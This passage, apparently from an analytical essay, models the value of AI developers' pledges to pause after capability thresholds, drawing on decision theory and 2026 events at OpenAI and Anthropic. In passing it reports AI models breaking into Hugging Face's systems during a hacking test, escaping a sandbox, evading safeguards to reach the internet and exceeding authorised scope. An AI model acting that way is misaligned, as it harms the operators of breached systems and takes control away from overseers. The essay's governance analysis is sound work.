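Being certain that the developer would pause after a crossing is worth 13.2 units in the example, but no real pledge brings certainty. Suppose outsiders put the chance of a pause after a crossing at 0.55 for a developer that has made a pledge and at 0.2 for one that hasn't. A crossing with a pause is 55 units better than a crossing without one (−10 instead of −65). The simple estimate of the pledge's value multiplies the chance of a crossing by the rise in the chance of a pause and by the benefit of a pause:

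0.3 × (0.55 − 0.2) × 55 ≈ 5.8

This credits the pledge with the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.55. But developers choose whether to make pledges, and those that do are probably more careful than the rest to begin with. If only developers that would have paused anyway with probability 0.5 make pledges, then 0.5 is their baseline and the pledge has added just 0.05:

0.3 × (0.55 − 0.5) × 55 ≈ 0.8

An outsider who hears of the pledge can still welcome it as news worth 5.8 units, because a developer that seemed average has turned out to be careful. But about 5 of those units reflect what the developer was already like before the pledge.

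An insurer assessing how risky this developer is should use 0.55, regardless of where it came from. The source does matter to a minister deciding whether to put political effort into getting the developer to make a pledge, because that effort would achieve only the 0.8.

### Good news and good advice

The two figures correspond to two theories of rational choice. *Evidential decision theory*, the tradition of Jeffrey's desirability, recommends the act that would be the best news. *Causal decision theory* recommends the act that can be expected to have the best effects. Cantwell (2012), in *Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the formulas for both. Each takes an average of the values of the possible outcomes, but they weight the outcomes differently:

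evidential value of an act = sum of P(outcome | act) × value

causal value of an act = sum of P(if I were to do it, the outcome would follow) × value

The evidential weight is the probability of the outcome given that someone did the act. The causal weight, from a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, is the probability that the act would lead to the outcome. The two weights are the same for most acts, but they differ when the act is a symptom of something else that matters.

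*Deliberationally Useless Conditionals* (2018) describes a man called Charlie, whose friends wonder whether he can still afford their expensive hotel. One of them sees him in a Maserati dealership and tells the others that if Charlie buys a car there, he can afford the hotel. This is reasonable, since people who buy Maseratis are usually rich. But the same statement would be terrible advice for Charlie, who is short of money and was at the dealership only because his prospective son-in-law works there.

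"If a company makes a safety pledge, it will probably pause" can be true simply because careful companies tend to do both. In that case, a government that made every company sign a pledge would not make them more likely to pause, just as giving people Maseratis would not make them rich.

Gibbard's story of Sly Pete, which the same paper retells, resembles pledges even more closely. Pete is playing poker against Stone. An accomplice, Zack, has seen Stone's hand and signalled it to Pete. Zack hasn't seen Pete's hand, but he knows that Pete won't call unless he is sure to win, so he can say with confidence, "If Pete calls, he will win." In fact Pete has the weaker hand, so if he took Zack's sentence as advice and called, he would lose. Similarly, a company's lawyers may approve only the pledges that the company expects to find easy to keep. An observer who knows this can be confident that if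 the company signs, it will keep its word, but that confidence is not a reason to push the company into signing a harder pledge.

Philosophers disagree about how to mark the conditionals that are useful for making decisions. Gibbard and Harper used the subjunctive ("if I were to"). Cantwell thinks this was an unfortunate choice, because people also use subjunctives to reason backwards from an act to what must have come before it. Keith DeRose thinks ordinary indicatives can guide decisions unless they rest on such backward reasoning, though *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals* disputes that this is quite the right test. It is still a good rough test for pledges. If someone expects a pause because the pledge shows what sort of company made it, that reason supports the 5.8 as news but is not evidence of the pledge's effect.

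### What a free promise tells outsiders

A pledge identifies a developer as careful only if careless developers don't make the same pledge. Suppose a quarter of developers are careful and have a 0.5 chance of pausing after crossing the threshold, while the rest have a 0.1 chance. An outsider who can't tell them apart puts the chance at 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2, as in the example. If only the careful developers pledge, a pledge raises the estimate to 0.5, before counting any effect it has on the developer's behavior, and the estimate for a developer that declines falls to 0.1. If all developers pledge, the outsider learns nothing about which ones are careful.

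Economists call an action that reveals a hidden quality a *signal*. In Michael Spence's classic example from 1973, a degree can show employers that a worker is able even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able workers find the degree harder to get. A high cost isn't enough if it is the same for everyone. Suppose a pledge earns any developer goodwill worth 4 units to its business. If the pledge costs every developer 3 units, they all make it, and if it costs every developer 5, none of them does. Making the pledge distinguishes careful developers from the others only if it costs the careful ones less than 4 units and the others more than 4.

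A bare promise to pause later is weak evidence that a developer intends to pause, because it may be easiest to make for the developers that least intend to keep it. A developer gives up almost nothing when it makes the promise. It gives up more only if a model later crosses the threshold and it keeps its word. A developer that privately expects to break its word can ignore most of that later loss, apart from whatever it would lose by being caught.

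Loose wording makes a pledge even easier to make. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, concedes that companies' if-then commitments are often relatively vague and explicitly marked as early or exploratory. He defends this as the fastest way to get workable risk management started, since companies can notice problems and improve. He may be right, but a careless company can also sign a vague, provisional document without much worry. OpenAI's essay of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, contains a promise that is easier still to make. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. It thinks every frontier lab should be willing to commit to the same, and it is hard to imagine one refusing.

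The parts of a pledge that a developer must pay for now, such as regular testing and a larger security team, probably distinguish careful developers from less careful ones better than the parts that apply only later. A careful developer would have paid for much of this anyway, so the pledge adds less to its costs than to those of a less careful one.

### "Will pause" and "would pause"

"If the threshold is crossed, they will pause" and "if it were crossed, they would pause" sound like the same claim. Cantwell notes that this is usual for statements about the future. For example, "if you open the window, the room will cool" conveys the same message as "if you were to open the window, the room would cool."

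The difference is clearest in statements about the past. Most people accept "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did," because somebody certainly killed him. Far fewer accept "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." Similarly, suppose a developer has visibly not paused for two years. "If one of its models crossed the threshold, the developer carried on" is certain, because there was no pause. "If one of its models had crossed the threshold, the developer would have carried on" is much less certain. In the example, the indicative "if there was a crossing, the developer paused" now has a probability of 0, as in Lewis's proof. But the counterfactual "if there had been a crossing, the developer would have paused" has a probability of about 0.15 (140 of the 940 histories without a pause), if the earlier table also describes what would have happened.

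The two can also differ about the future. Cantwell imagines a proud chief engineer whose staff have inspected a dam and found no cracks. He can say that if the dam had been going to break within the next day, his engineers would have found cracks. But he knows they found none, so he can't say that if it does break, they have found cracks. He would have to say that if it breaks, they are less skilled than he thought. A developer whose tests have just put its model far below the threshold is in the same position. It may be true that if the model were dangerous, the tests would have shown it and the developer would have paused. But if the model is in fact dangerous, the tests have missed it, and the developer will probably carry on.

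The indicative is the right one for predicting how the two years will go, since only actual crossings do any damage. The counterfactual is better for judging a company after a quiet year, or for predicting what would happen if someone caused a crossing that would not otherwise have occurred.

Stefánsson claims that the desirability of a counterfactual can't be reduced to the desirability of plain facts. The claim rests on cases where people reasonably care about what could have been. The best-known case is the Allais paradox, which Bradley and Stefánsson use to make the argument. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. These preferences are inconsistent under standard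 expected-utility theory, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from each option.

A natural explanation is that ending up with nothing is worse for someone who would have had a million by choosing differently. If only what happened counted, ending up with nothing would be equally bad in both gambles. Bradley and Stefánsson extend Jeffrey's theory so that an outcome includes what would have happened otherwise, and they show that people with such preferences can still be maximising desirability. They also find that the extra conditions needed to recover the standard theory imply very implausible principles about belief.

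Applied to pledges, the argument is that two years in which a developer never reaches the threshold could contain the same events and still differ in value, because in one of them the developer would have stopped if it had reached the threshold. Whether it would have stopped may depend on ordinary facts about the developer, such as how stubborn its chief executive is. But someone who values living alongside a company that would stop doesn't value that stubbornness for its own sake, and would be just as content if the board supplied the restraint. Whether the argument is right matters little in the example, because giving this preference a modest weight raised the value of certainty only from 13.2 to 13.76.

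Companies make counterfactual claims about themselves too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he runs, keeps going partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he would find out if this belief were wrong, or why he would then stop. The objection seems fair, because the condition is a change in the company's own beliefs. Anthropic could be sincere and still continue past the point where it ought to stop.

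### Work done before the trigger fires

A pledge can change what a developer does long before a model crosses the threshold, and the calculations so far leave this out. The most detailed account of this effect comes from Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on its policy and led the 2026 rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to give help it is supposed to refuse) better than they would without something very like the policy. His claim covers a narrow set of uses, chiefly help for novices with chemical and biological weapons.

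The policy set a standard for how hard Anthropic's models had to be to trick once they became capable enough. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, a system that screens conversations for dangerous requests, largely because of that pressure. Much of the remaining work required cooperation across a busy company. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into live products and keep them cheap to run. Staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked and decide who could have an exemption. Partners that offer the models on other platforms had to run the same classifiers. The policy gave all these people one stated goal and an officer who met regularly with their departments to hold them to it. Karnofsky thinks that without the policy, only some of them would have prioritized the work, and the models would have stayed easy to trick.

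Anthropic switched on the protections in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It hadn't shown that a model had crossed the threshold, and more than nine months later Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The policy worked less well for security. It produced a concerted push, much of it on limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. Karnofsky considers this a pretty good bet, but worries that it drew effort away from dull, general improvements. The next level of protection would have required keeping out state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to reach that level in the time available without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect, and the earlier urgency disappeared. A pledge seems to drive preparation best when the target is hard but achievable.

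This is one insider's judgement of what his company would otherwise have done, and he says he is unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved all the energy it got. His account also supports his own view that such policies can work without ironclad commitments. If he is right, some of the effect came from having a published goal with somebody in charge of it, which a developer could have without promising to pause.

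Even so, the preparation a pledge prompts could easily be worth more than the added chance of a pause. The careful developer's pledge raised the chance of a pause from 0.5 to 0.55, for a gain of 0.8. If the pledge also leads the developer to build safeguards that improve the outcome of a crossing without a pause from −65 to −55, the gain is larger. The probability of such a crossing is 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135, so the safeguards add about 1.4, before subtracting their cost. They would add more at a developer that was less likely to pause.

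### The pauses of 2026

The baseline is hard to estimate for a real company because nobody can observe the same company reaching the same threshold both with and without its pledge. The next best evidence is how developers behave when no pledge requires them to stop. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back work in several ways, mostly for reasons other than a published threshold.

| Step | Date | Main reason given | Did a published threshold require it? |
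|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays parts of Astra's development and release | August | Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks | It required stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI pauses certain frontier training for two weeks | Announced 18 August | The Hugging Face incident | OpenAI cites the incident |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | Announced 31 August | Alignment and security | No pause commitment in force |
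| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | September | Safety and security work | OpenAI names none |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Safety concerns in internal tests | Unclear |
| Anthropic delays pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks | Announced 30 November | A higher standard of alignment and security | No |
| Anthropic tries out a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones | Announced 30 November | Time to study each new model | No |

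The clearest case of a threshold affecting a developer's behavior is OpenAI's flagship model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, declared that the model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model meets it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI says this level requires stronger safeguards during development and before release, and that it had delayed parts of both over the previous several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. OpenAI therefore acted before the formal declaration, but the requirement was for safeguards, and OpenAI itself judged when they were good enough.

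The training pause overlapped with these delays but had a different cause. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to better isolate its training systems and expand monitoring. Astra had played no part in the break-in. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also traced the pause to a model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that the pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models intended for deployment, and that OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. When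 it declared the crossing four days later, it was holding back only some smaller experimental runs.

It is therefore hard to say what the threshold caused. *Path to Astra* describes the two-week pause in its section on safeguards for critical capabilities, but links it to the incident. OpenAI might have paused after such an embarrassment even without the framework, and if the incident hadn't happened, it might have responded to the threshold with new safeguards and kept training.

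OpenAI has said little about its September pause. It says that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". Business Standard reported that this followed an incident in which an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), a secondhand account, also attributes the decision to internal researchers' safety concerns and mentions no threshold. A threshold may still have played a part, because if the new model was at the Critical level, as Astra was, OpenAI's framework would have required safeguards against unauthorised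 actions before release.

Anthropic's case is simpler because in February it had dropped its commitment to pause. That commitment was no longer in force when Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. The longer delay followed, and StanislavKrym (2026) posted the key passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. According to that passage, Anthropic had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models, and so moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei says that no incident prompted this, and he calls Anthropic's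 steps voluntary and unilateral. Because the standard was new, no earlier pledge can have required the delay.

The delay was limited in scope. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that smaller-scale research continued, and that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. The 14-day wait is narrower still. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. The wait is a small conditional pledge whose condition will probably be met soon.

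A delay should be a better signal than a promise, provided that it really happened and that it hurt the developer. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether outsiders can check either condition, since only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic decides when the work is done. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pre-training some models and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. The best evidence of a delay is Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October, rather than Amodei's essay. The filing had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors, and Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement there would have carried legal risk.

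It is harder to tell whether the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. The rise doesn't show that the delay did no harm, because other things could have raised the price. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, and Amodei's essay also described how quickly Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software.

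These cases suggest that the chance of a short, partial pause without a binding threshold is well above zero, at least at these two companies and after a public scare. Anthropic's delay is the strongest evidence, because the company had withdrawn its promise to pause. But none of this shows what a developer would do if a model crossed a threshold without public alarm and the safeguards were a year away. Companies announce their pauses but seldom disclose when they considered one and decided against it, so we can't estimate from these cases how often they pause. Both companies also had public safety policies throughout, which may have influenced how their staff reacted.

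If the pauses persuaded an outsider to raise the example's baseline from 0.2 to 0.4, while adherence stayed at 0.55, the pledge would be worth 0.3 × 0.15 × 55, or about 2.5, instead of 5.8. The pledge would add less because the developer would be more likely to pause without it. For the same reason, the outlook without any pledge would improve from −16.2 to −12.9.

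## When the trigger is tied to the developer's incentives

The estimate of 5.8 multiplies the average rise in the chance of a pause (0.35) by the average benefit of a pause (55). This gives the right answer only if the rise and the benefit are uncorrelated. With the same averages, the pledge could be worth about 1 if the developer keeps its word mainly when little is at stake, or more than 10 if it does so mainly when a lot is at stake.

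Careful developers may also be more likely to pledge. That is a separate problem, so I assume here that the pledge causes the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.55.

### Mild and severe crossings

The −65 used so far for a crossing without a pause is an average. Suppose half of all crossings are mild and half are severe. Without a pause, a mild crossing counts as −20 and a severe one as −110. With a pause, either kind counts as −10, so a pause is worth 10 after a mild crossing and 100 after a severe one, which is still 55 on average. The baseline is 0.2 for both kinds, so the expected value without a pledge is still −16.2.

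Now suppose the pledge raises the chance of a pause from 0.2 to 0.9 after a mild crossing, but leaves it at 0.2 after a severe one. Average adherence is still 0.55. The thousand histories now look like this.

| Kind of crossing | Histories | Pauses without the pledge | Pauses with the pledge | Benefit of each pause | Total benefit of extra pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 150 | 30 | 135 | 10 | 1,050 |
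| Severe | 150 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 0 |

The pledge leads to 105 extra pauses worth 10 each, or an average of 1.05 per history across a thousand histories. The simple estimate used the same 105 pauses but a value of 55 for each.

If the pattern is reversed, so that the pledge raises the chance of a pause by 0.7 after severe crossings and not at all after mild ones, the 105 extra pauses are worth 100 each and the pledge is worth 10.5. If the average rise is 0.35 and the pledge never makes a pause less likely, this is the highest possible value, and the original pattern gives the lowest.

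The general rule uses *covariance*, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. It is positive if they do and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. For any two quantities,

average of (rise × benefit) = average rise × average benefit + covariance of rise and benefit

The averages and covariance here cover only the histories with a crossing. In the unfavourable pattern, after mild crossings the rise is 0.35 above its average and the benefit is 45 below its average. After severe crossings, the rise is 0.35 below average and the benefit is 45 above. The product of the two differences is −15.75 in both cases, so the covariance is −15.75. The average of rise times benefit is then 0.35 × 55 − 15.75 = 3.5, and multiplying this by the 0.3 chance of a crossing gives the pledge a value of 1.05. In the favourable pattern, the covariance is +15.75, so the average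 is 35 and the pledge is worth 10.5.

An average adherence figure can therefore be very misleading. Suppose another pledge does nothing after mild crossings and raises the chance of a pause after severe ones from 0.2 to 0.27. It is also worth 1.05, but its average adherence is only 0.235. A ranking by how often the developer would pause would put it far behind the first pledge, although the two do equal good.

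The remedy is to estimate adherence separately for each kind of crossing before averaging. But outsiders will probably have much better evidence about mild crossings than severe ones. If models improve step by step, mild crossings will tend to come first, so a company could build an excellent record of pausing before it faced a severe one. In the unfavourable pattern, that record would be genuine, but outsiders could learn nothing from it about the cases that matter most.

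### Dangerous models are often valuable ones

A developer has more reason to break a pledge to pause when the model it would have to hold back is more valuable to it. If the most dangerous models are also the most valuable, developers will be least likely to keep their pledges when a pause would do the most good.

Dangerous capabilities and commercially valuable ones do seem to go together in some fields. Finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill as writing and repairing software, which customers pay for. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that its model Astra had shown significant advances in both coding and cybersecurity in the same round of internal tests. GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's first model at the "High" level for cyberattacks, one step below Critical, was a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated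 California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described its release in February as part of an effort to win back the lead in AI-powered coding.

The trigger is most closely tied to the developer's incentives when the threshold concerns AI research. As GovAI explains, Anthropic now sets this threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Such a model could be dangerous because safety work might not keep up with the faster progress. The same speed would help the developer build every later model, and the developer would lose that advantage by pausing.

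A pledge triggered by a model's ability to help with biological weapons is probably easier to keep than one triggered by its ability to do AI research. Few customers want help with weapons, and a developer can block many of the dangerous requests while selling the rest of the model's abilities. The chance that a developer keeps its pledge may therefore vary a lot between thresholds in the same policy, and an estimate that is accurate for the weapons threshold may be far too high for the AI research threshold.

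### Crossings come when rivals are close

A developer is more likely to cross a capability threshold when rivals are close, because it has more reason to train its next model quickly. Pausing would also lose it more customers then, since they can easily switch to a rival. An outsider who judges the developer by how it behaves when competition is weaker will therefore overestimate how likely it is to keep its pledge, even if every crossing is equally bad.

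Suppose the two-year period is equally likely to be calm or a tight race. The chance of a crossing is 0.1 in a calm period and 0.5 in a race, an average of 0.3. If a crossing happens, the pledge raises the chance of a pause by 0.7 in a calm period and not at all in a race, an average of 0.35. In a thousand such periods, 250 of the 300 crossings happen in a race, where the pledge has no effect. The other 50 produce only 35 extra pauses. Even if each extra pause is worth 55, the pledge is worth about 1.9, not the 5.8 that comes from multiplying the averages (0.3 × 0.35 × 55).

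The outsider's average rise is wrong here because it includes years in which no model crosses the threshold. The identity avoids this mistake because every average in it covers only crossings. The mistake is easy to confuse with the one about mild and severe crossings, where the outsider has the right average rise but ignores how the rise varies with the benefit.

People at the leading companies say they are now in a race. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's unilateral pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). These companies have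 an obvious interest in describing the pressure as severe, since severe pressure excuses them for carrying on. But if they believe what they say, they should expect to cross their next thresholds when pausing is hard.

### The developer decides whether it has crossed

A pledge normally takes effect when the developer declares that it has crossed the threshold. If the developer crosses the threshold without saying so, the pledge will probably do little to stop it.

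A developer might pause after every crossing it declares, and after an undeclared crossing pause for other reasons with the baseline probability of 0.2. If it declares seven out of eight mild crossings and no severe ones, its chance of pausing is 7/8 + (1/8 × 0.2) = 0.9 after a mild crossing and 0.2 after a severe one. This is the unfavourable pattern, and the pledge is worth 1.05. Yet the developer could truthfully say that it had paused every time it declared a crossing.

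A developer's incentives can sway its risk assessment even if it doesn't lie. Karnofsky describes a potentially vast "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but can't make a compelling case that it is high either. An honest assessor could defend either finding there, so the consequences for the company can easily decide which one the assessor chooses.

Karnofsky also gives a first-hand account of this pressure at Anthropic before it dropped its commitment to pause. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold for weapons or for AI research would have required the company to pause or slow down on its own. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky thought that a declaration could be extremely damaging to the company, with little discernible benefit to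 the public. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. He felt similar pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough, since adequate safeguards would also make a pause unnecessary. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

His account is good evidence that the pressure existed. He was close to the decisions, and admitting this about his own company is awkward, although it also helps his case for dropping the commitment. His opinion that no call was unreasonable is weaker evidence. People under pressure are poor judges of whether they gave in to it, and a series of findings can each be reasonable yet all lean the way the company wanted.

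Anthropic's early switch to stronger protections in May 2025 didn't require a long pause, but declaring that it had crossed the next threshold would have. These two situations resemble the mild and severe cases, but Anthropic never declared the higher crossing, so nobody knows whether it would have paused.

GovAI lists this problem among Anthropic's justifications for the change. It says Anthropic had a perverse incentive not to declare that a higher threshold had been reached, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Failing to declare it could give outsiders a misleading picture of the risk. GovAI itself also warns that keeping the pause commitment and relying on the escape clause would have given Anthropic another perverse incentive, to argue that it was adding only a little to the risk that rivals already posed even when it was adding a lot.

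A pledge could therefore make a pause less likely in severe cases. Without a pledge, a company might openly report a dangerous result, and its board or the government might then make it stop. Having made one, the company might be more reluctant to report the result. If this reluctance lowered the chance of a pause from 0.2 to 0.13 after severe crossings, the loss would cancel the benefit of raising it from 0.2 to 0.9 after mild ones. The pledge would then be worth nothing, although average adherence would still be about 0.52, far above the baseline of 0.2.

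Karnofsky expects Anthropic to find it easier to be honest in its new Risk Reports because its conclusions have fewer drastic consequences. That is plausible, but GovAI points out that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside review of part of Anthropic's February report, also found problems that a pause commitment doesn't explain. It noted that surveys like the one Anthropic used have difficulty getting well-calibrated answers, and it criticised the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

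The definition of the AI research threshold also leaves a lot of room for judgement. In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported, and believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason. This estimate doesn't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, which is two years of progress in one at the 2018–2024 pace, because METR used the previous year's pace as its baseline and measured only one kind of task.

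### Disputed findings at OpenAI

Developers don't always understate what their models can do. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, it treated the model as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution in 2025.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring special safeguards at the High level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that these were necessary only if the model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. As Nolan reported, OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts to conclude that the model lacked this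 ability. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI readily declared the model High, but whether it owed the extra safeguards depended on a second finding, which OpenAI also made.

A more serious dispute followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, which involved OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Several outside experts said the models appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI's framework required a halt to further development (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*). OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the standard and said it was conducting a review. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought they met it on a plain reading but saw room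 for dispute. One route to Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the break-in may not have included the most severe kinds.

In August, OpenAI said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, not Critical. In September, it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, so it evidently hadn't given the unreleased model that label either. OpenAI may have been right, since it had its own test results while the critics were relying on news of one incident. But the wording would have been very useful to a company that wanted to avoid an expensive finding.

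Astra is the best evidence on the other side, because OpenAI doesn't seem to have hidden a crossing. On 7 August, it announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached only the night before, while its tests were still preliminary. However, it paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security controls. The finding hurt OpenAI, but much less than one that would have stopped all work on the model for a year. OpenAI was also under intense scrutiny at the time, so staying silent would have been risky too.

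OpenAI can change the rule as well as apply it. On 18 August, after the company's first warning about Astra and before its final declaration, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. A rewrite can make a policy stricter. The final say also stays within OpenAI and its foundation. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's Safety Advisory Group may review its determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

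These cases are too few to estimate how often developers miss or avoid finding that a model has crossed a threshold, and outsiders hear only about cases that lead to an announcement or a public dispute. They do suggest that a developer will declare a crossing on incomplete evidence when it finds the consequences acceptable. Nobody has yet seen a developer do so when its own rules would have required a long, complete halt.

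Turning the pledges into law doesn't necessarily remove the problem. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about whether they have. Violations could cost millions of dollars. But the developer still writes the framework and, in practice, usually makes the first judgement about whether its conditions hold. The threat of a fine should make developers more likely to keep a pledge once they declare that a threshold has been crossed, but it also gives them another reason not to declare it. The ban on misleading statements counters this, but it is hard to enforce when the developer can point to ambiguous wording, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex. Johnston called the law's demands a low floor: adopt a plan of your choice, be honest about it, and change it as needed. An outside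 auditor with enough access could reduce the developer's control over whether a threshold is found to have been crossed.

### When the pledge changes the chance of a crossing

All these calculations have kept the chance of crossing the threshold at 0.3 with or without the pledge. That follows the independence assumption behind the value of the indicative conditional, which is that a developer that would pause is as likely to reach the threshold as one that wouldn't.

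In a real pledge, whether the threshold is crossed probably depends in part on whether the developer expects to keep its word. A developer that expects to keep it has a reason to stay below the threshold, because crossing it would mean having to stop. It could train a smaller model, leave some dangerous material out of the training data, or wait until its safeguards were ready. A developer that expects to break its word has much less reason to do any of this.

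Suppose 55 percent of developers with a pledge would pause after a crossing and 45 percent wouldn't. If both groups had a 0.3 chance of crossing, adherence, the share of crossings followed by a pause, would be 0.55. Suppose the developers that would pause then become more cautious, and their chance of crossing falls to 0.2. They now account for 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11 of the total chance of a crossing, and the others for 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.135. Adherence falls to 0.11/0.245, or about 0.45, because the developers willing to pause cross less often. No developer has become less willing to pause. An outsider who looked only at what happened after crossings would conclude that the pledges had become weaker, even though they were preventing crossings.

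To value this effect, go back to the unfavourable pattern, with adherence of 0.9 after mild crossings and 0.2 after severe ones. With the pledge, a mild crossing has an expected value of −11 and a severe one −90, so the average crossing counts as −50.5. Without the pledge it counts as −54. If the pledge also lowers the chance of a crossing from 0.3 to 0.25, and the crossings it prevents are an even mix of mild and severe, its value is

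0.25 × (−50.5) − 0.3 × (−54) ≈ 3.6

The extra pauses account for 1.05 of this, as before, and avoided crossings account for the rest, about 2.5. Preventing one crossing in six is worth more than twice as much as the extra pauses, even though those pauses raise average adherence from 0.2 to 0.55.

The pledge is worth about 1.6 if the developer avoids only mild threshold crossings, and about 5.6 if it avoids only severe ones. The developer probably has the strongest reason to avoid a crossing that would mean a long pause, but only if it expects to honour the pledge in that case.

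This fall in the chance of a crossing comes from the developer changing what it builds, unlike the fall produced by the material conditional. Outsiders may find it hard to confirm this, because a developer that rarely crosses the threshold will report very few crossings, and so will one that crosses it often but avoids declaring it.

The pledge could also make crossings more likely. If it reassures the public or persuades a government that action is unnecessary, the developer may move faster. In the unfavourable pattern, raising the chance of a crossing from 0.3 to just over 0.32 would cancel the pledge's value of 1.05.

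Some proposals try to make a crossing less likely in the first place. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures perplexity on a fixed sample of company code that it keeps out of training. Because the metric applies to the basic model before the later stages of training, a developer might see a limit approaching and stop short. Such a pledge could be valuable even if it had no effect on what happened after a crossing. In the example, lowering the chance of a crossing from 0.3 to 0.25 would by itself be worth 0.05 × 54 = 2.7.

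IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open what the monitoring milestone would be, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it. The developer would still have as much reason to declare the milestone met as Anthropic's staff had to declare their safeguards on track.

### Pausing with a clear lead

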